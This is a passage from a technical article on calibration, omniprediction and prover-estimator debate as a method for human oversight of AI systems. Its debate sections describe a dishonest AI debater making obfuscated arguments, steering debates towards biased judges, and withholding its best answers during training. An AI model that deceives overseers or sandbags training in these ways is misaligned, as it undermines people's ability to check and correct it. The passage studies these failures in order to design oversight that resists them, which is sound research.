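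Suppose the predictor gives 0.9 to a batch of answers of which only 60% are correct. Based on the prediction, the judge should expect an average payoff of $4 \times 0.9 - 3 = 0.6$ per accepted answer, but the actual average is $4 \times 0.6 - 3 = -0.6$. Outcome indistinguishability can rule this out using a checker barely more complicated than the judge's own decision.

### The judge's decision rule as a checker

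Write $u(a, y)$ for the payoff of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and $a(x)$ for the action the judge takes on case $x$ after seeing the prediction. The received payoff is the average of $u(a(x), y)$ over real outcomes. The promised payoff is the same average over outcomes drawn from the predictions. The algebra that gave a checker's advantage now gives

$$\text{received} - \text{promised} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(p^*(x) - p(x))\,\big(u(a(x),1) - u(a(x),0)\big)\,\big].$$

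The last factor is the judge's stake in the outcome, which in the example is $1 - (-3) = 4$ when the judge accepts an answer and 0 when the judge rejects it. The gap is therefore four times the advantage of a checker that accepts when the prediction is at least 0.75 and the answer is correct. Any other payoffs can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the checker then accepts with probability equal to the rescaled payoff. If the payoffs span a range $R$ and this checker's advantage is at most $\varepsilon$, the promised and received payoffs differ by at most $R\varepsilon$.

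On the overrated batch, the checker accepts 90% of outcomes drawn from the predictions and 60% of real ones. Its advantage is therefore 0.3, and four times that is 1.2, the difference between 0.6 and −0.6. If the batch is a fifth of all cases and the other predictions are accurate, the advantage across all cases is 0.06, which still exceeds a tolerance of 0.05.

The checker has to see the prediction. Otherwise, overrated answers can go unnoticed if underrated ones offset them in every group the checker can identify.

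High-stakes decisions need a small tolerance. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the judge's payoff may fall short by 0.2 per case. Reducing that shortfall to 0.01 requires a tolerance of 0.0025. By the audit formula, measuring even this one advantage that precisely takes about 1.7 million records.

### Decisions that nobody named in advance

*Decision calibration* requires that the losses a chosen set of decision-makers expect from the predictions match the losses they receive. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) introduced it for outcomes with many possible labels, where full calibration needs a number of records exponential in the number of labels. If each decision-maker chooses among a limited number of actions, decision calibration needs a number of records only polynomial in the numbers of actions and labels. In tests on skin-lesion and ImageNet images, recalibrating predictors this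 way led to better decisions than existing methods. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient with many labels, even for two actions.

Decision calibration protects only the decisions in the chosen set. Suppose 90% of all answers are correct, and a predictor assigns probability 0.96 to an arbitrary half and 0.84 to the rest. Our judge accepts every answer and gains an average of 0.6 per answer, exactly as predicted. A second judge, who loses 19 on each wrong answer, accepts only answers rated 0.95 or above. That judge expects to gain an average of 0.2 on each answer rated 0.96 but loses an average of 1.

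For yes-or-no outcomes, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) show in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* that testing thresholds is enough to protect both judges, and every other judge who takes the predictions at face value. Each value $\theta$ has its own checker, which accepts when the prediction is at most $\theta$ and the outcome is "yes". In the version that Noarov and Roth prove, if none of these checkers has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, the promised and received payoffs differ by at most $3\varepsilon$ for every payoff function with values between 0 and 1.

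This works because a judge's stake in "yes" never falls as the predicted probability of "yes" rises. If a judge switched to an action with a smaller stake in "yes" as "yes" became more likely, at least one of the two choices would have been a mistake. Because the stake never falls, it can be written as a sum of upward steps, each corresponding to a threshold checker.

Passing every threshold test is a weaker requirement than calibration. Suppose a predictor uses ten values equally often, and its errors at successive values alternate between $+0.1$ and $-0.1$. Every prediction is off by 0.1, but neighbouring errors cancel in the running total, so no threshold checker has an advantage above 0.01. Our judge's payoff is therefore off by at most 0.04 per case. This bound would not cover someone who acted only on, for example, the third and fifth values, but no payoff function makes that the best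 response to the predictions.

### Keeping a promise and deciding well

A judge can earn exactly the payoff the predictions imply and still decide badly. Suppose half of the answers cite a source, and 90% of those are correct, compared with 30% of the others. A predictor that assigns 0.6 to every answer is perfectly calibrated. A judge who relies on it rejects every answer, expects a payoff of 0 and gets 0. But a judge who ignored the predictor and accepted only the answers that cite a source would earn $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ per case.

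*Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced a guarantee against this. Fix a set of payoff functions and a class of rival rules, each of which picks an action from the description of the case. For a payoff function $u$, let $a_u(v)$ be the best action if the probability of "yes" is $v$. A predictor is an omnipredictor, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,u(a_u(p(x)), y)\,\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(c(x), y)\,\big] - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every payoff } u \text{ and every rival rule } c.$$

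The papers state this with losses, which are payoffs with the sign reversed. The developer trains the predictor once, and each judge can choose a payoff function afterwards. The true probability $p^*$ is an omnipredictor for every set of payoffs and rivals. The definition is useful because much simpler predictors also satisfy it.

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, derive the guarantee in three steps:

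1. Imagine that outcomes really were coin tosses drawn from the predictions. The predictions would then be the true probabilities, so no rival could beat a judge who takes them at face value.
2. Suppose that the judge's own payoff changes by at most $\varepsilon_1$ when real outcomes replace the coin tosses. Gopalan and colleagues call this condition decision OI, and calibration implies it.
3. Suppose also that every rival's payoff changes by at most $\varepsilon_2$. They call this hypothesis OI. On real outcomes, no rival can then beat the judge by more than $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$.

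The constant prediction of 0.6 satisfies decision OI but not hypothesis OI:

| Rule | Promised payoff | Received payoff |
|---|---|---|
| follow the predictions (reject everything) | 0 | 0 |
| accept answers that cite a source | −0.3 | 0.3 |

A checker that accepts correct answers with a source has an advantage of 0.15, a quarter of the 0.6 gap in the second row. Repairing the predictor with this checker and its counterpart for answers without a source gives predictions of 0.9 and 0.3, and the judge then accepts the half it should.

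A rival's action doesn't depend on the prediction, so hypothesis OI is a form of multiaccuracy. If the rivals only accept or reject, the predictor only needs to be accurate on average over the cases each rival accepts and over the whole population. If it is also calibrated, it is an omnipredictor for every bounded payoff function. Gopalan and colleagues train such predictors by alternating between multiaccuracy repairs and recalibration, both of which lower the squared loss. If the learner that searches for errors guarantees a correlation of 0.05, their method needs at most about 400 searches, ignoring constants. The corresponding bound for full multicalibration with tolerance 0.05 is about 64 million.

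Rivals that choose from a continuous range, such as how much money to lend, are harder to cover this way. *Omnipredictors* showed that multicalibration still suffices if the loss is convex in the action and changes at a limited rate. Take all the cases with one prediction:

- Multicalibration implies that the rival's average action is about the same among those that turn out "yes" as among those that turn out "no".
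- Because the loss is convex, replacing the rival's varied actions with that average can't raise the expected loss.
- The rival therefore does no better than a single fixed action, and the judge already takes the best fixed action for that prediction.

Even perfect multicalibration does not ensure that the predicted loss of a rival is accurate. Gopalan and colleagues construct a perfectly multicalibrated predictor whose estimate of the difference between a rival's loss and the judge's is off by at least 4/9, on a loss that ranges from 0 to 4. The judge is still right to follow the predictions, but would misjudge how much better that is than following the rival.

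Good decisions don't require accurate probabilities either. In the example with sources, suppose the predictor assigns 1 to answers with a source and 0 to the rest. The judge accepts the answers with a source and earns 0.3, the most anyone could earn from this information. But the predictions imply that the judge will earn 0.5, and their average is also 0.5, although 60% of the answers are correct. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that omniprediction does not require even the average prediction to match the average outcome. A larger set of payoffs leaves less room for such errors. For example, the second judge, who loses 19 on a wrong answer, would accept the answers rated 1 and lose an average of 1 on each.

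So a judge who wants to know what a decision will earn should ask for decision OI as well as omniprediction.

### What omniprediction costs

According to Okoroafor and colleagues, the number of records that the 2022 omniprediction method needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$. They reduced this to about $d/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the rivals and payoffs together, by using thresholds in place of full calibration. Learning to maximise a single payoff already takes that many records, apart from logarithmic factors, so protecting all the other judges requires almost no extra data.

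Their method produces a randomised predictor. Gibbs and Tibshirani removed the randomness for proper losses in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025). Noarov and Roth (2026) did so for bounded losses in general, at nearly the same rate.

These rates assume that the trainer can go through the whole class of rivals. Okoroafor and colleagues also give a method that uses the class only through a learner that returns the best-fitting rule. This method needs about $d/\varepsilon^4$ records, and they left open whether a more efficient one exists. Multicalibration over a suitable class implies omniprediction, and Okoroafor has since shown how to train multicalibrated predictors through such a learner with $d/\varepsilon^3$ records, so the answer seems to be at least partly yes.

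The table takes $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and rivals that only accept or reject, with $d = 400$, and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Method | Records grow as | Number of records |
|---|---|---|
| omniprediction, 2022 | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | 10 trillion |
| omniprediction through a learner, 2025 | $d/\varepsilon^4$ | 64 million |
| multicalibration through a learner, 2026 | $d/\varepsilon^3$ | 3.2 million |
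| multicalibration, unlimited computation | $1/\varepsilon^3 + d/\varepsilon^2$ | 168,000 |
| omniprediction, unlimited computation | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 160,000 |

Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that multicalibration is strictly harder than omniprediction, but the last two rows show that the two can need similar amounts of data when the class is complex. The difference matters more for simple classes and small tolerances.

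The difference is clearer when a forecaster makes one prediction per round and the outcomes can be arbitrary. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) reports that current methods keep the total shortfall near $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, for any finite set of bounded losses and a finite class of rivals. Over a million rounds, that shortfall averages roughly 0.001 per round, whereas multicalibration error can't fall much below 0.01.

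Results for outcomes with more than two values are more recent. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) gives online methods that are efficient whenever learning against the rivals is efficient. Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues study simple models that compute weighted sums of a case's features in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026). For a fixed number of labels and under a condition on the features, they prove that on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ records are enough and, in the worst case, necessary.

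### Where the guarantee stops

The payoff guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose two sources supply equal numbers of answers, and all of the first source's answers are correct but only 60% of the second's are. If a predictor gives every answer 0.8, the predicted payoff is 0.2 per answer. The actual average is also 0.2, but it combines a gain of 1 per answer from the first source with a loss of 0.6 per answer from the second. An omnipredictor can likewise do worse than a rival within some group if it makes up the difference elsewhere.

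As a remedy, *Panprediction* (2025) proposes a predictor that competes with the rivals on every task in a chosen collection, where a task can be a group of cases. Noarov and Roth show that a deterministic predictor can achieve this with close to the optimal number of records. Small groups still need separate attention, as they do in an audit. Under a stricter standard, swap omniprediction, the rival can use a different rule for each value the predictor gives. Okoroafor and colleagues note that this standard is equivalent to multicalibration for convex losses.

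The guarantee also compares the judge only with rivals in the class. If the claims are of the form "this number is a square modulo $N$", a constant prediction of 1/2 leads the judge to reject everything and earn 0. Somebody who knows the prime factors of $N$ could earn 0.5 per claim by accepting exactly the true ones. The omniprediction guarantee still holds, because no rival in a class of feasible rules does noticeably better than 0. A judge can ask for a larger class, but that requires more data and a harder search. In 2023, Dwork and colleagues extended omniprediction to losses that depend on information about the individual case, as when a wrong answer about a drug dose does more harm than one about a film.

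All of this assumes that decisions don't affect the outcomes. Suppose a school predicts that some students have a 60% chance of passing and gives them a tutor, after which 80% pass. The prediction may have been right about how they would have done without a tutor, but it gives the wrong payoff for tutoring them. The proof of omniprediction also fails, because it compares all decision rules on the same outcomes, and a rule that assigned no tutors would have produced different ones. Kim and Perdomo have extended the framework to "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they describe.

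The guarantee can also fail when the population changes. If the first source in the earlier example stops sending answers, a judge who relies on the prediction of 0.8 goes from gaining 0.2 per answer to losing 0.6. Multicalibration on the two sources would have prevented this, because the predictor would have predicted 1 for the first source and 0.6 for the second, and the judge would have rejected the second source's answers from the start.

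More generally, if each case $x$ becomes $w(x)$ times as common as before, a checker's advantage in the new population is

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(x)\,(p^*(x) - p(x))\,D(x)\,\big]\,\Big|,$$

with the average still taken over the old one. This is the old advantage of a checker that weights its verdicts by $w(x)$. If the weights never exceed $W$ and the class contains that checker after division by $W$, the new advantage is at most $W\varepsilon$. A group that grows from 1% of cases to 50% has a weight of 50, so a tolerance of 0.002 becomes 0.1. Gopalan and colleagues cite work that extends multicalibration to changes of this kind, known as covariate shift. The calculation requires $p^*(x)$ to stay the same for each case. If a source keeps sending the same kinds of answers but becomes less reliable in a way that their descriptions don't reveal, no reweighting of old records will show it,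 and the judge needs new outcomes.

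## Questions whose answers are never observed: indistinguishability in prover-estimator debate

Every audit and almost every training method so far has relied on cases with known outcomes. A hospital eventually learns which patients survived, but someone who asks an AI system whether a large program is free of security holes may never learn the answer, and may have no similar questions with reliable answers. They do have a judge who can check small steps, such as whether one function returns the right value for one input. Debate between AI systems is meant to turn that limited ability into a verdict on the whole claim, and outcome indistinguishability offers a way to deal with debate's best-known weakness.

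### Splitting a claim until a judge can check it

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed recursive debate in 2018. One AI system makes a claim and splits it into subclaims that together imply it. An opponent picks a subclaim to dispute, and the first system splits that subclaim in the same way. This repeats until the disputed claim is small enough for a human to check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a proposed change to a large program. The opponent says that some function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that calls a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up a version number. Even very long arguments need few rounds. If checking an argument takes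 a million steps and each round halves the disputed part, 20 rounds are enough.

All of this assumes that the opponent can find the flaw. The original theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so they always could.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a problem that arises when debaters have limited computing power. Let $N$ be the product of two large secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that $N$ is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that $N$ is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to $\sqrt{N}$ into ten intervals, and claims for each interval that it contains no factor of $N$.

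Exactly one of these subclaims is false. For $N = 8{,}051 = 83 \times 97$, the square root is just under 90, and the false subclaim is the one about the interval containing 83. The opponent can find this factor by trying every number. If $N$ has 300 digits, the opponent knows that one of the ten subclaims is false, but neither debater knows which. A guess is right one time in ten, and the opponent has to guess right in about 150 rounds in a row before the debate reaches a single number that the judge can test.

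Arguments like this are called obfuscated arguments. They are easy to produce, and both sides may know that they contain a flaw that neither can locate. They arose without prompting in Barnes's experiments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues think debaters may tend towards them in some settings.

An earlier protocol, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), avoids the problem by making the debater write out the entire argument in steps a human could judge. For the software change, that would mean documenting every piece of code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This gives up the main advantage of recursion, which is that the debaters only have to work out the disputed part.

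### Betting on the direction of an error

Prover-estimator debate gives the opponent, now called the estimator, an easier job than finding the flaw. The estimator assigns each subclaim a probability of being true, and the debater who made the claim, the prover, has to show that those probabilities are wrong.

The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the original question "yes" or "no", and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The protocol tosses a coin with that bias, and the prover earns a small initial reward if the toss matches its answer.
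2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high or too low, or declines to bet.
3. The prover splits the claim into $q$ subclaims. An agreed rule, such as "all of them hold" or "most of them hold", determines whether the claim is true given the answers to the subclaims.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims one at a time, and the protocol tosses a coin for each. Each probability can depend on the earlier tosses. The rule then turns the results into a verdict $v$ on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
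5. If the estimator's earlier probability for the claim was $p$, a bet on "too low" pays the prover $v - p$ times the round's stake, and a bet on "too high" pays $p - v$ times the stake. The estimator pays this amount, or receives it if it is negative.
6. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
7. In the last round, the human judge's verdict replaces the coin tosses.

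The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round and are highest when the judge decides. The prover must also supply the evidence for the last round without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor that evidence to how the debate went.

Suppose the estimator assigns a claim a probability of 0.9, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 0.5. A prover who bets that 0.9 is too high then wins 0.4 of the stake on average. An estimator whose probabilities are consistent from round to round loses nothing in these checks, but the judge may still test it.

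The prover's bets and its choice of subclaims act as a checker. The bets make money only if the prover can compute the direction in which the true answers differ from the estimator's probabilities. If the probabilities are outcome indistinguishable for every checker the prover could run, the prover can expect to win at most a small amount. The true answers replace the recorded outcomes used earlier, except that nobody records them.

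### One false subclaim among ten

The factoring example shows how an estimator can defend itself without finding the flaw. The estimator runs the Miller–Rabin test and assigns the claim "$N$ is prime" a probability of 0. It must then assign probabilities to ten subclaims, one of which is false.

If the estimator gave each of them an independent probability of 90%, all ten would hold with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. This contradicts the 0, and a prover who bet "too low" would win 0.35 of the stake. The estimator can avoid this by letting each probability depend on the earlier tosses. It gives the first subclaim 9/10. As long as every toss comes out true, it gives the second 8/9, the third 7/8, and so on, down to 0 for the tenth. Once a toss comes out false, it gives every remaining subclaim 1. Exactly one subclaim then comes out false each time, so the verdict on "$N$ is prime" is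 always "false", in agreement with the 0. Each subclaim still has an overall probability of 90%.

The prover now picks an interval and bets. Since it can't tell where the factor is, its choice is free of factors 90% of the time. A bet on "too low" therefore has an expected payoff of

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0,$$

and so does a bet on "too high". If the prover splits the interval into ten smaller ones, the estimator gives each of those 99%, then 99.9% in the next round, and so on. The prover never learns anything it could bet on. It also gets no initial reward, because the estimator gave its false answer a probability of 0. Neither player has found a factor, but the lie has earned nothing.

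### Why suitable probabilities always exist

The estimator could solve this example because the flaw was equally likely to be in any interval. Most arguments don't have this symmetry, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general lemma.

For a question $x$ with $q$ subclaims, there are $2^q$ possible combinations of true and false answers. Let $h(x)$ be the estimator's list of probabilities for these combinations, and let $g(x)$ be the list that gives probability 1 to the correct combination. A checker $f$ sees the question, a combination $z$ and the estimator's list, and returns a number between $-1$ and 1. For any class of checkers and any $\delta > 0$, the lemma states that there is an $h$ with

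$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim g(x)}\big[f(x,z,h(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim h(x)}\big[f(x,z,h(x))\big]\,\Big| < \delta \quad \text{for every } f \text{ in the class,}$$

where the averages also run over questions. A circuit of size $O(2^{2q}/\delta^2)$ that can call the checkers is enough to compute this $h$.

The proof is a version of the repair loop for lists of probabilities. It uses online gradient descent, a method for making a series of choices when each choice brings a new loss function:

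1. Start with the list $h_1$ that gives every combination the same probability.
2. If some checker has an advantage of at least $\delta$ against the current list $h_t$, choose its sign so that it returns higher values on average for combinations drawn from $h_t$ than for the correct ones. Call it $f_t$.
3. Define the loss of any list $h$ as $\ell_t(h) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_z f_t(x,z,h_t(x))\,\big(h(x)_z - g(x)_z\big)$.
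4. Take a small step that lowers this loss by shifting probability away from combinations to which $f_t$ gives high values. Adjust the result so that the probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1, and return to step 2.

At every step, the current list has a loss of at least $\delta$, while the truth $g$ has a loss of 0. So if the loop runs for $T$ steps, its average loss exceeds that of the truth by at least $\delta$. A standard theorem limits this excess to $3DG/(2\sqrt{T})$, where $D$ is the largest possible distance between two lists, at most $\sqrt{2}$, and $G$ is the largest length of a gradient, at most $2^{q/2}$. Therefore

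$$\delta \le \frac{3\sqrt{2}\cdot 2^{q/2}}{2\sqrt{T}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T \le \frac{4.5 \cdot 2^q}{\delta^2}.$$

Each step evaluates a checker on all $2^q$ combinations, so the total is on the order of $2^{2q}/\delta^2$ calls to the prover's functions. At $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 100,000 calls for five subclaims, 100 million for ten and 100 trillion for twenty.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of checkers. The bound for an algorithm that Dwork and colleagues published in 2022 grows only in proportion to $2^q$, but it includes a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of checkers. When the checkers are neural networks, that logarithm is roughly the number of weights, which can be in the billions. With ten subclaims, the extra factor of $2^q$ in the first bound is only 1,024.

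### A construction that nobody can run

Step 2 of the construction compares the estimator's list with the correct answers. Nobody has those answers here, and computing them could take exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the July 2026 version of their paper that the algorithm "cannot be run". Anyone who could run it would already know the answers and wouldn't need a debate.

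The finished estimator applies a fixed sequence of corrections, each of which calls the prover's functions, so it doesn't need the correct answers. The lemma shows that a suitable sequence exists and isn't too long, but it gives no feasible way to find one. The estimator is like the small circuit that recognises squares modulo $N$ because it has the prime factors built in.

A developer would instead train the estimator on its losses in actual debates and hope that it came close. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this will work. AISI suspects that the exponential-time algorithm is unavoidable, and lists proving or refuting this as an open problem. It also asks for natural assumptions that would allow a polynomial-time version. Proposals in which AI systems report Bayesian probabilities face the same difficulty, because exact Bayesian inference can also take exponential time. AISI suggests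 that the reported probabilities might only have to be outcome indistinguishable from the exact ones.

### Honest arguments must survive small errors

The estimator's defence against a lying prover also works against an honest one. Suppose $N$ is prime, and the prover truthfully claims that none of the ten intervals contains a factor. A dishonest estimator can give "$N$ is prime" a probability of 0 and spread its doubt over the intervals as before. Its probabilities are consistent, and its error shrinks tenfold in every round. By the time the judge tests a single number, the error is about $10^{-150}$, so the estimator faces almost no penalty for denying a true claim.

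Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is $(\epsilon, \rho)$-stable if changing every subclaim's probability by less than $\epsilon$, whatever the outcomes of the earlier tosses, changes the probability of the conclusion by less than $\rho\epsilon$. Their main theorem takes $\rho = 1/2$.

Suppose ten subclaims are all true, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and the estimator gives each subclaim 90%. A conclusion that requires all ten then fails 65% of the time, while one that requires at least six fails less than 0.2% of the time. The permitted change is 5%, so only the second argument is stable. The definition excludes long chains of reasoning in which every step must hold, including most mathematical proofs in their usual form. It suits arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence, such as a review of medical trials whose result stays the same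 when any one trial is left out.

Stability alone doesn't stop an estimator from reducing its errors gradually, so the stakes also have to rise. To make the required increase easy to calculate, the appendix to the July 2026 version measures stability by an argument's sensitivity $s$. This is the largest factor by which the error in the conclusion can exceed the largest error in a subclaim's overall probability. For example, suppose an argument has ten subclaims, all of them true. If the conclusion requires all ten, $s$ is 10. If any six are enough, at least five must fail together to overturn the conclusion, so $s$ is $10/5 = 2$.

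Suppose a claim holds if at least six of its ten subclaims are true. All ten are true, and each rests on ten further subclaims in the same way. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0.2, an error of 0.8. It can stay consistent by assigning an 80% chance that a random five of the subclaims are all false, which puts each subclaim's probability off by only 0.4. In the next round it can reduce the error to 0.2 in the same way, and then it faces the judge.

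| Stakes | Saved on the initial reward | Lost in front of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| equal in every round | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| doubling each round (1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The lie yields a net gain when the stakes are equal in every round, but a net loss when they double each round. In general, if the stakes rise by a factor of $s$ each round, the estimator can't gain by reducing its errors gradually, because the penalty for the remaining error rises to match each reduction.

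### What the theorems guarantee

Let $n$ be the question's length in bits, and suppose checking the full argument takes about $n^c$ steps. The main theorem has two parts.

*Completeness* concerns an honest prover. Suppose most questions have stable arguments, and the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in those arguments. Then the prover has a strategy that earns at least $(1-\epsilon)/n$ on average in debates on those questions, against an estimator of any size.

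*Soundness* concerns a dishonest prover. For every prover strategy and every $\eta > 0$, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{n} + \eta.$$

The theorem gives the estimator's size, counting calls to the prover's functions, as $O(q\,2^{2q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2)$, where $d$ is the number of times the debate splits a claim. The detailed proof gives $2^{3q}$ instead of $2^{2q}$ because the estimator must also output its whole list of probabilities.

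Soundness requires neither stable arguments nor subclaims that anyone can answer. If the prover has no stable argument for a true claim, the debate may fail to reward the truth, but a good enough estimator still keeps the reward for false claims low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness rather than safety.

The two parts lead to a theorem that treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then chooses its best response. If almost all questions have stable arguments that the prover can answer, then in every approximate equilibrium the prover answers more than a fraction $1 - 4\epsilon$ of the questions correctly, which is over 90% at $\epsilon = 0.025$. The order of moves matters because the lemma constructs an estimator for one fixed prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the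 estimator several times for each update to the prover.

The payoff gap of about $1/n$ is a large improvement on recursive debate with a critic who guesses. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $c = 4$, such a critic may find a hidden flaw only once in a trillion debates, while prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after about a thousand.

The estimator's size reduces this advantage. To separate honest from dishonest provers, $\eta$ must be smaller than $1/n$, which makes the bound on the estimator's size grow roughly as $n^3$, so the bound is smaller than the full argument only if $c$ is above 3. The theorem also treats $q$ as a constant because it doesn't depend on $n$, but its formula for $q$ is about $c\,(8/\epsilon)^c$. For $c = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is roughly 160 million subclaims per round, ignoring constants, and $2^{2q}$ is a number with nearly 100 million digits. The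 theorem describes how the required computation grows for very long questions and doesn't establish whether any debate someone might actually run would be feasible.

### Has the protocol solved the problem?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes praised the technical work in a comment but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading. (The July 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract only claims to "mitigate" the problem.)

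She objects that the original difficulty was completeness. Some honest arguments are long and fragile, and a judge needs to distinguish them from dishonest arguments that look the same. Rejecting everything that might be obfuscated is safe, but it rejects those honest arguments too. In her view, the protocol does not solve the examples she started from. She hoped for a protocol that could detect when debaters have a quick way to tell which step of an argument is wrong, even if the argument is fragile.

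Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on other debate research, replied that most people who knew about the problem should still change their views substantially if it now affected only completeness. He asked whether Barnes instead worried that proving a small estimator exists was too weak a result to matter in practice. The theorems support Barnes on the factoring example, because they don't help an honest prover whose argument depends on every interval. How far they support Pfau depends on how close a trained estimator comes to the one in the lemma, and nobody has shown that it comes close.

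Irving and Barnes agreed that more experiments with human judges are needed. Irving also said that the estimator needs roughly the same knowledge as the prover, an assumption that the paper expresses through its shared set of functions. If the prover is a much stronger or very different model, it may produce arguments that the estimator can't counter.

Another commenter asked what happens if human judges are consistently biased, for example because they underrate claims with negative wording. The prover could steer the debate towards claims where the bias helps it. An estimator that predicted the biased verdicts might then contradict its own earlier probabilities. Irving replied that this is a big issue, because biased judgements can make even a check of every branch unsafe, and debate only speeds up that check.

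AISI lists further gaps. An honest prover must know the probabilities of its subclaims accurately to choose where to continue. Most real arguments also contain at least one unstable point, such as the initial interpretation of the question, where one mistake could ruin everything that follows. The theorems assume that everyone knows which parts are unstable, which isn't realistic for debates in ordinary language. The protocol also has no place for counterarguments, because the estimator can only give probabilities. A player might also deliberately withhold its best answers so that training never reinforces them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists guarantees against this failure to explore among the things debate would need besides a solution to obfuscation.

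### Evidence that fails together

Adding evidence can sometimes make an unstable argument stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an idea that John von Neumann developed in the 1950s for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. For every question to the judge in the full argument, the prover supplies several independent pieces of evidence, and the majority determines the answer. They prove that a stable argument exists if there is enough independent evidence for each question.

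Combining evidence helps mainly when the errors are independent. Suppose each piece of evidence misleads the judge 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of 21 pieces is wrong about once in 700,000 cases. If all 21 rely on the same flawed source, they are all wrong 10% of the time, and adding more pieces doesn't help. An unreviewed forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works through this case and points out that checking pieces one at a time can't reveal whether their errors are independent, because each has an error rate of 10% either way.

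Weak correlations also limit what voting can achieve. With a correlation of $c$ between the errors of any two pieces, $m$ pieces are worth only as much as

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,c}$$

independent ones, as measured by the variance of their average. At $c = 0.01$, that never exceeds 100, even with a billion pieces. Somebody who studied many past debates could estimate such correlations and discount the evidence accordingly, but a dishonest prover can choose which hidden source its evidence shares.

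This weakens the claim that stability matters only for usefulness. If developers use voting to make arguments stable, safety also depends on whether the evidence is independent, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The protocol can't check for independence by asking the judge more questions of the same kind. AISI adds that human biases tend to be shared between judges and to persist over time, so asking several people doesn't ensure independence either.

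### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, as the prover and the estimator. Stronger language models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct.

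Training ran for up to 100 iterations. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every iteration to lower its squared loss on subclaims that the stronger models had labelled. They updated the prover every five iterations to raise its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no upward trend, and its squared loss stayed noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout.

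Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale, because rewards that favour honesty in equilibrium may not provide a usable training signal, but they don't regard it as a refutation of the theory. Their evidence that the failure is structural is thin. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the prover could not reliably split a claim into relevant parts. They also didn't test any obfuscated arguments. However, their estimator didn't become well calibrated even with labels for individual subclaims, which the protocol would not normally provide. This suggests testing whether a model can estimate the probabilities of subclaims at all before training it against a prover, as Guan and Hou propose.

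### Sampling subclaims instead of estimating them

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a protocol that avoids the estimator's construction. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The second debater then either wins at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive, or picks a subclaim at random with carefully chosen probabilities.

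Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of the 66 answers are lies. Checking one of the 66 papers at random finds a lie with probability at least $17/66$, or about 1/4. If the debater had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could have been enough to make a false claim look true, and a random check would have found it only one time in 50. The protocol can reject the 50-paper argument as too sensitive.

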